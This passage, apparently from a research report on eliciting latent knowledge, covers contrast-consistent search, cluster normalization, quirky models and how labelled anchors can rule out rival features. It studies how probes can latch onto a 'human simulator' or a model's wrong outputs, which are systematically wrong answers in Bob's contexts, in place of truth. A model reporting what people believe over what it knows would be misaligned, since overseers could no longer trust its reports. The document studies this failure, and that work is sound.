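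ICM's task description usually settles which label means "right", and some logical rules can help. Suppose three solutions to a maths problem give the answers 12, 15 and 18, and only 12 is right. The swapped labelling marks both 15 and 18 as right, which breaks the rule that two different answers can't both be right. The rule about negations doesn't exclude the swap, because a claim and its negation still have opposite labels afterwards. It is worth using both kinds of rule where possible, since each excludes some labellings that the other permits.

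### Another consistent feature

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. Take an arbitrary property h(q) that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an odd number of letters. Now give each contrast pair these scores:

p⁺ = h(q), p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

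The two scores add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero as well. The loss cannot be lower than that. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h(q), so CCS's answers depend only on whether the number of letters is odd. (A real probe's scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can approach this solution but not quite reach it.)

A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be changed to match any yes/no property without changing its loss. On each question where the probe's answer differs from the property, p⁺ is replaced with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This is the same swap of true and false as before, applied only to those questions. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the consistency term and the symmetric confidence term are both still 0.01.

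The theorems show that such scores exist, but not that a linear probe can produce them or that training would find them. At first sight, a linear probe should often fail to produce them. Suppose each prompt contains a film review and a verdict, "positive" or "negative", and ends in one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed". The final word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that detects only "Banana" gives both halves the same score, and the consistency term penalises it.

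Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how a probe can find the word anyway. They cite evidence that language models also represent combinations of features along directions of their own. One such combination is "the verdict is 'positive' and the last word is 'Banana', or the verdict is 'negative' and the last word is 'Shed'". A probe along that direction would give these scores:

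| Last word | Text with the verdict "positive" | Text with the verdict "negative" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, as the consistency term requires. If the two words are equally common, each column averages one half, so subtracting the average "positive" and "negative" activations does not remove the combination.

A model may represent many such combinations, and the CCS loss tends to favour the most prominent. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction, after mean subtraction. Laurito and colleagues write the spread of the difference between them as

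Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which gives confident scores. The last term adds to the total when the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which gives consistent scores. A direction along which the two halves differ widely therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents. It is also the kind of direction that the principal-component method picks, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more items than their accuracies alone would predict.

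### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting features in the prompts. Their main model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ran CCS, the principal-component method and k-means (a standard clustering method) with 50 random seeds each.

The first experiment added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without these words, all three methods (CCS, the principal component and k-means) classified the reviews well. With the words added, their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). The principal component and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The 50 CCS probes varied, but a substantial number identified the word perfectly. Logistic regression on the correct labels still worked well, so the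 activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews.

The effect depends on the model and the task. The principal component and k-means did well despite the planted words when the task was to identify the topic of a text. The planted words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then presented a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This took only one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla, but several with T5-FLAN-XXL.

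Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes could produce these results without representing Alice's beliefs or anything else about her. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer, so a probe would only need to check whether the two words match.

The third experiment is the most relevant to anchors. The prompt gave three worked examples in which Alice identified the topic of a text, but never her opinion of the text in question. In the modified version, she answered correctly unless the topic was a company, which she refused to name because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on these texts, although the probes did well on other topics. The principal component and k-means mostly stayed accurate on both kinds of text.

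The texts on other topics resemble an easy set. Alice is right about all of them, so even a thousand correct labels on such texts would not distinguish a probe for her answers from a probe for the truth. One label on a text about a company would count against the probe for her answers. This is a small-scale version of the human simulator problem, except that in this experiment people can easily label the items Alice gets wrong.

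Later replications found weaker effects. In Laurito and colleagues' version of the second experiment, Alice's opinion distracted the probes of several models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, few CCS probes tracked her opinion, though their average accuracy on the reviews was only 56%. In the third experiment, CCS stayed accurate on all three models that Laurito and colleagues tried, so the effect did not replicate. Farquhar and colleagues had also found no such effect with T5-FLAN-XXL. An unstated opinion can therefore mislead CCS, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one model.

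### How many rivals a real model represents

The theorem applies to any yes/no property, but a linear probe can find only properties that the model represents, and training tends to find only those represented strongly. Very few models are likely to strongly represent whether a question has an odd number of letters, and real datasets don't usually have "Banana" at the end of half their prompts.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argues that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and then identify the right one. If so, a few outside labels might be enough to identify it.

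Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These sets of beliefs are each roughly consistent, so a stricter consistency check would probably accept them too. Roger also reports that many mutually perpendicular probes reach both a low CCS loss and high accuracy. Their accuracy on labelled examples doesn't determine which probe to trust where researchers have no labels.

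The reply succeeds against most of the rivals in the theorem. It leaves a smaller group of features that are prominent, consistent and usually agree with the truth. "What most people believe" is an obvious candidate. Prominent rivals also occur without anyone planting them, as political leaning did in the 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues.

The wording of the prompt can also affect which feature is most prominent. Laurito and colleagues used Mistral-7B to judge claims from CommonClaim, a dataset that includes many common misconceptions. The principal-component method scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% when they added an instruction to interpret each claim literally and avoid common myths. Logistic regression on the correct labels scored 81% with both prompts, so the instruction had made the right direction easier to find without labels but had not made more information available to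 a linear probe. Someone with no labels would have had to guess which prompt was better.

### Removing distractors without labels

Laurito and colleagues also tried to repair the problem without any labels. Their method, cluster normalization, changes the way that CCS subtracts averages:

1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of its two texts. One text is true and the other false, so the average should not depend on which is which.
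2. Group the pairs into clusters with similar averages. If the planted words are prominent, "Banana" prompts and "Shed" prompts should end up in different clusters.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from the "positive" texts and the average "negative" activation from the "negative" texts, and rescale both groups.
4. Train CCS or find the principal component as usual.

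The score table for "Banana" and "Shed" shows why this can work. Among the "Banana" prompts, every "positive" text scores 1 on the combined feature and every "negative" text scores 0. Subtracting the averages for that cluster therefore removes the feature, but subtracting the averages for the whole dataset does not.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review experiments with Mistral-7B and got these accuracies on the reviews:

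| Accuracy, % | Planted words | Alice's stated opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |
| Principal component | 51 | 68 |
| Principal component with cluster normalization | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression on correct labels | 94 | 85 |

The gains are large in three of the four comparisons. They also reflect how the probes behave on ordinary data, because the researchers applied the clustering only to the training set. But the method did not change the gap between the plain and literal wordings of the CommonClaim prompts. Laurito and colleagues expected this, because cluster normalization can remove features unrelated to truth but cannot separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

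If a cluster happens to contain only true claims, subtracting its averages could remove the difference between true and false, as can happen in an unbalanced dataset. This is more likely because the method allows clusters as small as five pairs.

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on GSM8K. Each prompt contained two solutions to a maths problem and a sentence giving the answer "a professor" had reached, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. They don't say why, but one possible reason is that Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which would produce two neat clusters, whereas the professor's answer was a different number for each problem. The distracting feature was whether that number matched a particular solution, and the clusters may have formed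 around something else, such as the subject of the problem.

This single test used one planted feature, so it doesn't show that the method never works outside film reviews. But a user without labels couldn't tell whether the clusters had captured the distraction. That makes cluster normalization a poor substitute for anchors, though it takes little effort to try alongside them.

### A concept the model does not connect with the task

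Label-free methods can also find a sensible concept that is not the one the user meant. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. The only task description was to judge which poem was better. ICM, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did no better than random guessing.

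The search may have worked correctly. A base model has some idea of what makes a poem good, and labels based on that idea can predict one another well even though they have nothing to do with the sun. The model can surely tell which poem contains the word, but nothing in the task description or the objective favours that criterion.

In this case a better description would solve the problem, because "prefer poems about the sun" is easy to write down, but many real criteria are harder to describe. The biology group may have a stricter idea than the base model of what it means for a mechanism to "explain" a result, and may find it easier to give examples than a definition. Labels on a few simple, uncontroversial explanations could convey some of that standard. Even a large set of labelled number comparisons would not convey it, because comparing two numbers does not involve judging an explanation.

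## Choosing the easy labels: how many and which

An anchor can exclude a wrong labelling only if that labelling gets the anchor wrong. Suppose the label-free objective accepts N wrong labellings, or rivals, and each matches the truth on any one anchor with probability a. If the anchors are independent, the expected number of rivals that match all k of them is

N × a^k

With 1,000 rivals, the numbers are as follows:

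| Chance that a rival matches the truth on one anchor | Rivals left after 10 anchors | Rivals left after 50 anchors | Anchors needed to leave fewer than one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 349 | 5 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 904 | 605 | 688 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no number is enough |

The number of rivals matters little. Starting with a million rivals instead of a thousand only doubles the number of anchors needed in the first three rows. The chance of a match matters much more, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the number of anchors by almost 70.

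In practice, rivals differ in how often they match the truth, and the ones that match most often determine how many remain. If 990 of the 1,000 match half the time and the other ten always match, about ten remain after 20 anchors, and those ten still remain after 20,000.

Real anchors are also rarely independent. The rival "the first number is larger" matches the truth on every comparison of the form "A is larger than B", so no number of these comparisons can rule it out. The true sentence "Nineteen is smaller than sixty" alone rules it out, because its first number is not larger.

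Anchors should therefore include items on which the truth and a suspected rival disagree. Telling truth apart from political leaning requires anchors that include true and false statements from both sides. Telling it apart from "what most people believe" requires popular misconceptions that the labellers can check, such as "Bats are blind".

### The effect of one wrong label

If a group rejects every labelling that disagrees with an anchor, one wrong anchor label makes it reject the true labelling. When 1% of anchor labels are wrong, the group keeps the true labelling about 61% of the time with 50 anchors and 37% of the time with 100. Under this rule, adding more anchors of the same quality makes the group more likely to reject the true labelling.

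The group could instead tolerate one mismatch. Leaving fewer than one of the 1,000 rivals on average then takes 14 anchors instead of 10 if each rival matches half the time, and 89 instead of 66 if each matches 90% of the time. The increase is modest, and tolerating one mismatch works well against random errors.

When the anchors contain mistakes that people tend to make, the human simulator from the 2021 report makes the same mistakes. Tolerating a mismatch then keeps the truth among the candidates but doesn't put it ahead of the simulator. A group with 50 anchors may therefore gain more from having a second person check them and dropping the doubtful ones than from labelling 50 more.

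### Rivals that match the truth on every easy item

The human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, belongs in the last row of the table. No number of easy labels can exclude it, because people provide those labels.

A group can at least make the rival less harmful by checking its labels with tools. Few people can tell at a glance whether 4,391 × 27 = 118,557, but anyone with a calculator can confirm it. Anchors like this rule out "what a person would believe at a glance" and leave "what a careful person with a calculator would conclude", which is right more often but still fails on claims that nobody can check.

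Even if the labels can't exclude a rival, training may not find it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes experiments with such a rival. The models answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, so a probe trained only in Alice's contexts could learn either "the correct answer" or "what the model will output". Bob's mistakes are systematic. In addition problems, for example, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

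The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 tasks. They called the easiest quarter of each task's items easy and the hardest quarter hard. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. In the most demanding test, they trained a probe on Alice's easy items and applied it to Bob's hard ones, so the items became harder and the model's output became unreliable at the same time.

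On average, probes trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 for predicting the truth on his hard items. Probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87 on her hard items. The best probe trained on Alice's easy items, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard items, 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

The missing quarter was not missing from the activations. When the researchers trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts, it recovered 98% of the gap. The average also hides large differences between tasks. The best method recovered 92% on the sentiment of reviews, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. (For two tasks, the upper and lower figures were too close together for the percentage to mean much.)

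The choice of layer affected which of the two concepts a probe learned. Probes on middle layers mostly continued to report the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer l that satisfied this condition:

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

For example, if the best layer scores 0.90 on held-out easy items, the rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule needs only easy labels. Picking the layer with the highest score on the anchors is riskier, because both concepts score well on them.

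### Which items to give the label-free method

In the same experiments, the researchers tested whether label-free probes benefit from training on the hard items. They trained CCS and the principal-component method once on Alice's easy items and once on all the items, then tested both versions on Bob's hard items.

| Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard items | Trained on Alice's easy items | Trained on all items |
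| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component | 54% | 36% |

Here the extra items made both methods worse. This is a problem for combining the two sources, because the main attraction of a label-free method is that it can use the hard items. One possible reason is that the extra items came from both characters' contexts, which made the difference between Alice and Bob another prominent feature the probe could find.

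The result also depended on how the prompts were worded. The researchers repeated the test on Mistral 7B with prompts in many different styles, each ending in the question "Is the statement factually correct?" The principal-component method then recovered 67% of the gap when trained on all items and 64% when trained on easy ones. CCS still did worse with all items (39%) than with easy ones (52%). When the varied prompts lacked that closing question, CCS recovered nothing even from easy items, while logistic regression on contrast pairs still recovered 83%. Labels thus seem to make a probe much less sensitive to the format of its training data.

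The label-free probes had the advantage of rarely following the model's output, and those that scored well on easy items usually scored well on Bob's hard items too. For probes trained with labels, a high score on easy items predicted performance on hard ones less reliably. The researchers suggest looking for a method that learns from labels but shares CCS's tendency to find knowledge that doesn't depend on the context. This is a more specific reason to combine labels with consistency methods than the hope that they make different mistakes.

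When labels cannot separate the truth from a rival, easy items can still show what the model's activations look like when its output is reliable. The researchers took the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy items, fitted a multi-dimensional bell curve to them, and measured how far each new item lay from the curve's centre. For most kinds of probe, this distance separated Bob's hard items from Alice's hard items with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95.

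Such a detector gives a warning but not the right answer. It may also have responded partly to Bob's name, since it scored between 0.69 and 0.90 even on the two tasks where the models had barely learned his mistakes. A model that started to report human beliefs instead of the truth might not provide such a clear cue.

### When unlabelled hard items can exclude the rival

Unlabelled hard items can sometimes rule out a rival that matches every easy label. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that first learns from labelled data in which a "spurious" feature correlates with the correct label. The classifier then goes through self-training, learning from its own predictions on unlabelled data in which the feature is unrelated to the label.

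In one experiment with labelled photographs of celebrities, hair colour matched gender perfectly, so the labels could not show whether the task was to identify gender or hair colour. In the unlabelled photographs, the two were unrelated. A network trained on the labelled set identified gender with 81% accuracy in photographs where gender and hair colour were unrelated. Self-training raised this to 88%, and most of the errors it corrected were due to hair colour. The researchers kept the loss on the labelled photographs during self-training, so the method combined labels with a label-free objective.

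Their theory uses a linear classifier whose score is the sum of a contribution from the real signal and a contribution from the spurious feature. Self-training minimises the average of

exp(−|score|)

which is small when scores are far from zero, that is, when predictions are confident. Suppose the signal contributes 3 to an item's score and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 at random. The average loss is then (e⁻² + e⁻⁴)/2, or about 0.077. Without the spurious feature it is e⁻³, or about 0.050. The feature does more harm when it pulls the score towards zero than good when it pushes the score away, so training reduces its weight.

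On items where the signal contributes nothing, the spurious feature instead lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, because a push in either direction makes the prediction more confident. Self-training therefore removes the feature only if the signal is clear on enough of the unlabelled items.

Chen and colleagues prove that self-training drives the weight of the spurious feature towards zero under these conditions:

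- On the unlabelled items, the spurious feature is independent of both the signal and the correct label, and follows a bell curve.
- The signal forms well-separated clusters without abrupt gaps between confident and unconfident items.
- The starting classifier is already fairly accurate on the unlabelled items and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature.

An experiment with coloured handwritten digits shows why the starting classifier matters. When colour matched the digit on 95% of the labelled images, the network started with 82% accuracy on the kind of images that had no labels, and self-training raised this to 91%. When colour matched on 97%, accuracy started at 72% and self-training lowered it to 67%.

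"What a person would believe" meets these conditions poorly. On many hard items, people's beliefs are still somewhat related to the truth, and they are unrelated only where people do no better than guessing. Even there, belief splits items into two groups, "would believe" and "would not", rather than following a bell curve.

Suppose a classifier weights two independent features, truth and human belief, each equal to +1 or −1, and the squares of the two weights must sum to 1. Its loss is 0.37 if it uses only truth or only belief, and 0.62 if it weights them equally. From any other mixture, training moves towards whichever feature starts with more weight. Unlabelled hard items can therefore strengthen a preference for human belief as easily as a preference for truth.

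A later result, which a Stanford AI Lab post explains with pictures of cats and dogs, needs no assumption about how the labelled and unlabelled items are related. The classifier learns to match the starting labels while giving the same answer to neighbouring items, such as slightly altered versions of one picture. If the starting labels are wrong on fewer than a third of the items, the new error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the old one, where c measures how much a group of items grows when its neighbours within the same class are added. With c = 5, the error falls by at least half.

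The theorem is hard to apply to claims about biology. The group would have to know that the starting labels are right on more than two thirds of the hard claims, and it cannot check this. The theorem also requires each class to be connected through chains of neighbours. Rewording a claim keeps its truth value, but no series of rewordings can turn a true claim about cell membranes into a true claim about bird migration. The true claims therefore form many separate clusters, and according to the post, the assumptions may fail in that case.

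### How many labels the theory requires

The most encouraging theoretical result covers the case where unlabelled data have already revealed the two classes and labels only have to name them. It comes from Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*. They assume that the distribution of items within each class is known, but not which class is which or how common each one is. With u unlabelled and l labelled items, the error in excess of the best possible classifier's is about

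O(1/u) + exp(−D·l)

D = −ln( 2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx )

O(1/u) stands for a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/u, η is the share of items in one class, and p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions. The integral measures their overlap, from 0 for classes that never overlap to 1 for identical ones. If the classes are equally common and the overlap is 0.5, D is about 0.69, so each further label halves the second term and ten labels reduce it to about a thousandth.

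This resembles choosing the direction of a CCS probe, for which a handful of anchors should be enough. But the result assumes that the method has found the right two classes, which is the main uncertainty when there are several prominent features.

Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, analysed the case where the assumed classes are only approximately right. The excess error at first falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, as before. Once it is about as large as the mismatch between the assumed and the real classes, it falls only in proportion to 1/√l, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Beyond a certain number, more unlabelled items don't help. So if a label-free method has found something close to truth, a few trusted labels will identify it. Correcting the remaining difference takes many more labels, and these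 have to come from the region where the difference lies.

Qiu and colleagues analyse the more general problem of choosing among many possible labellings. They treat coherence as a penalty on description length. A labelling to which the model gives probability P takes B = −log₂ P bits to describe, so a coherent labelling has a short description. With k labelled items, they choose the labelling that maximises

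accuracy on the labelled items − √( (2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2k) )

The penalty grows with the length of the description and shrinks as the number of labels increases. A very coherent labelling can therefore score best despite a few mismatches, but only when labels are scarce.

They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every labelling's overall accuracy is within the same square root of its accuracy on the labelled items. The term log₂(1/δ) is added because greater certainty requires a wider margin.

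The standard version of this bound is somewhat tighter and takes only a few steps to derive. For a single labelling chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a basic result about random samples) limits the chance that accuracy on k random labels overstates the true accuracy by a gap g or more. The limit is exp(−2kg²). To cover all labellings at once, allow each a share of the total risk δ in proportion to its probability, which comes to δ × 2^(−B). Setting the two expressions equal gives

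k = (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2g²)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a gap of 0.1, a 10-bit labelling needs about 500 labels and a 200-bit labelling about 7,100. Qiu and colleagues' formula, which counts the description length twice, gives about 1,300 and 20,300 for the same two cases.

A 10-bit labelling has a probability of one in 1,024, so the smaller figure corresponds roughly to the earlier case of 1,000 rivals. If each rival matches the truth on 90% of items, the expected number that match all 94 anchors is 0.05. The bound requires 500 because it also covers labellings that get some of the labelled items wrong.

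Realistic labellings probably take closer to 200 bits than 10. If a model labels 1,000 items one after another and gives each label a probability of 0.87, the labelling takes about 200 bits. A 10-bit labelling would require a probability above 0.99 for every label. The 200-bit case requires more labels than there are items, and a group that could obtain that many would not need the bound. These bounds describe the worst case, so far fewer labels may be enough in practice, but the bounds do not justify relying on a few dozen.

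More fundamentally, the bound requires a random sample of the target items, and the anchors are not one. *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Mey and Loog, 2022), a survey of theoretical results in the field, describes the same requirement for the standard problem of labelling a fixed set of items. If the anchors are a random sample of easy items, the bound applies only to accuracy on easy items.

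Suppose people can label 30% of the target items, and a labelling gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the whole set could be as low as 28.5% if the rest of its labels are all wrong, or as high as 98.5% if they are all right. Labelling all of the easy items would not narrow that range much. When the anchors are number comparisons and the targets are claims about biology, none of the targets have trusted labels, so those labels alone put no limits on accuracy.

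Unlabelled data don't remove this risk. Mey and Loog report that, for a broad class of classifiers, there is always some possible set of correct answers for the unlabelled items that would make a semi-supervised method do worse than using the labels alone. Whether a combination helps therefore depends on assumptions about the data, and they point out that it is often unclear whether anyone can verify them.

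Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a model's training data already contradict most such beliefs, which makes those beliefs less coherent. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply is weaker against labels that match "what people would believe". People wrote most of the training data, so these labels may well be easier for the model to predict than the true ones.

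They also warn that in a narrow subject, unlabelled items can easily outnumber the relevant supervised examples, and that the loss of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. A few dozen labelled number comparisons with thousands of unlabelled biology claims could be such a case, although their theory also counts the model's original training data as supervision. By this reasoning, easy biology claims would be safer anchors, even if the group could label fewer of them.

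### A few good labels or many poor ones

A group with a fixed budget could pay experts for a few careful labels or buy many cheap, unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared these options in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. Their poor labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and their good labels came from the benchmark itself. They fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the poor labels first and then on the good ones. In the main comparison, they assumed that a good label cost $1 and a poor one $0.10.

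The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three common-sense datasets.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of poor labels in the best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, buying only poor labels worked best, because a few dozen good ones were too few to train on. With a lot of money, buying only good labels worked best, and in between, a mixture did better than either kind alone. At $257, the best mixture works out to roughly 135 good labels and 1,200 poor ones.

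Labels from bootstrapping or ICM resemble the poor labels, except that they take only computing time to produce. The middle of the table therefore most closely matches a group with around a hundred anchors and plenty of unlabelled items. However, the good labels covered the same kinds of items as the test, so the experiment shows the value of correct labels but not of easy ones.

Mallen and Belrose also put two labelled examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. With a $65 budget, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the fine-tuning labels but little on the quality of the labels in the prompt. If anchors are scarce, it seems better to train on them than to use them as prompt examples.

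Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, 256 to 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached about 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. That model had already been trained further as an assistant, which may have made its knowledge easier to bring out, so the result doesn't show that ten labels are enough for a large base model.

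Mallen and Belrose also tried choosing which items to label. After training on the poor labels, they bought good labels for the items the model was least certain about, those with a probability closest to 0.5. With a budget of $257, accuracy was 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error, and there was no gain at the other budgets.

This strategy is a poor way to choose anchors. Many of the items a model is uncertain about will also be too hard for people to label, and a model that has learned the wrong concept may be certain about the items that would reveal the error.

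Disagreement between candidate labellings is a better guide to which items to label. The biology group could train CCS from many random starts, run bootstrapping with several prompts, compare the resulting labels on a large pool of unlabelled easy items, and then label the items on which they differ. If two candidates agree on the whole pool but differ on the hard set, labelling the pool won't show which is more accurate. The group would then do better to write new easy items of a different kind, or to have its experts check a few of the hard claims on which the two candidates disagree.

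## Adding easy labels to a probe

A group can use its anchors at several points while training a probe. The table lists four procedures, ordered roughly from least to most use of the labels.

| Procedure | What the easy labels determine | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign choice | Which end of a label-free direction means "true" | The direction tracks something other than truth |
| Weighted ensemble | How much each of many label-free directions counts | No candidate direction tracks truth |
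| Joint loss | The probe's weights, together with the hard items | The probe uses one feature on easy items and another on hard ones |
| VINC-S | The probe's direction, together with three label-free criteria | A prominent rival outweighs the labels |

All four need activations from a particular layer, and choosing that layer can require hard labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K, which they could identify only because they had the correct answers. The biology group would have to choose the layer using easy labels, for example by taking the earliest one that does nearly as well as the best on held-out anchors.

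### Choosing the sign

The most cautious procedure trains the probe without labels and uses the anchors only at the end:

1. Train CCS, or find the first principal component, on the hard contrast pairs.
2. Score the anchors with the resulting probe and calculate the AUROC.
3. If the AUROC is below 0.5, reverse the sign of the probe's weights and offset.

The only setting is the number of anchors, and a few are enough if the probe works well on them. If the probe classifies 80% of easy items correctly in its better direction, a majority vote over 11 independent anchors picks the wrong direction about 1% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the vote is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 anchors, and reducing that to 2% takes about 100 anchors.

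A variant also adjusts the cut-off between "true" and "false". *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package whose version of CCS handles the sign with Platt scaling, a standard technique that replaces a probe's raw score s with σ(a·s + c) and normally fits a and c to labelled examples. A negative value of a reverses the probe, and c moves the cut-off. A cut-off fitted to number comparisons may be wrong for biology claims, but that doesn't affect the AUROC on those claims.

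Choosing the sign can't fix a direction that tracks something other than truth. If the label-free method has found a direction that tracks political leaning, the anchors only show which sign fits them slightly better. An AUROC close to 0.5 on the anchors is therefore a reason to reject the probe, even if there are enough anchors to determine its sign. Either the direction doesn't track truth, or the model represents truth differently on the easy and hard items.

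### Weighting many directions

If truth is only the fifth most prominent feature of the hard items, a method that returns one direction will probably miss it. A longer list of candidates may include it. Canavan and colleagues therefore collect many directions without labels and use the easy set to decide how much each one counts:

1. Take N = 128 or 256 candidate directions. These are either random or the first N principal components of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations on the hard set.
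2. Calculate the AUROC of each candidate on the easy set, A₁ to A_N.
3. Convert these values into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax with temperature T = 0.1.
4. Score each hard item with the weighted sum of the candidates' scores.

The weight of candidate i is

wᵢ = exp((Aᵢ − 0.5)/T) / Σⱼ exp((Aⱼ − 0.5)/T)

At this temperature, a candidate with a perfect AUROC gets 148 times the weight of one at chance, but there may be many candidates at chance. A single perfect candidate gets 54% of the total weight when 127 others are at chance, and 37% when 255 are. The candidates at chance do less harm than their share of the weight suggests, because their errors partly cancel out. A lower temperature would concentrate the weight on the best candidates, while a very high one would weight all candidates almost equally.

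Subtracting 0.5 doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.05 therefore gets almost no weight, even though it would score 0.95 if reversed. Since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, it makes sense to reverse every candidate that scores below 0.5 before calculating the weights.

The candidates' scores also differ in spread. The first principal component has the widest spread by definition, so it can dominate the sum even with a small weight. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling every candidate to the same spread, but this made results worse on GSM8K with a professor's answer in the prompt. Perhaps the later components contain mostly noise, which rescaling would amplify.

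A weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so the ensemble can't represent anything a single probe couldn't. But it does restrict how the easy labels can shape the probe. An ordinary probe on Llama 3.1 8B fits 4,096 weights to the easy labels, and many of those weights may concern features that occur only in number comparisons. With principal components, the labels can only reweight directions along which the hard items vary.

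Canavan and colleagues also built a version without labels. It adds the candidates one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the hard items and −1 otherwise. Comparing the two versions shows how much the easy labels contribute.

Principal components can mix truth with a rival that is correlated with it. The components are uncorrelated with one another on the hard set, but truth and "what a person would believe" probably are correlated. In the simplest case, where the model represents both equally strongly along perpendicular directions, one component measures truth plus belief and another measures truth minus belief. On anchors where belief is always right, the sum has an AUROC of 1, while the difference is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. The ensemble then relies almost entirely on the sum. The sum is close to zero on the hard claims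 where truth and belief disagree, so the ensemble would be undecided on those claims, which matter most.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a related method, DivDis, for classifying images and text. It uses the labels in the opposite order. DivDis first trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled items but make different predictions on the unlabelled ones, then chooses among them.

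In the paper's illustration, every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both fit all the labels. A single labelled cow in the desert is then enough to choose between them.

DivDis trains the classifiers together, as separate outputs ("heads") of one network, by minimising

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

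L is the loss on the labelled items. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled items, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. R stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled item the same label. Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything while using the same feature.

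One test of DivDis used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with every labelled waterbird on water and every labelled landbird on land. The unlabelled photographs included all four combinations. Ordinary training got 7% of the photographs right on the combination it handled worst, while DivDis got 82%. DivDis used 16 labels from the new photographs to choose between two heads.

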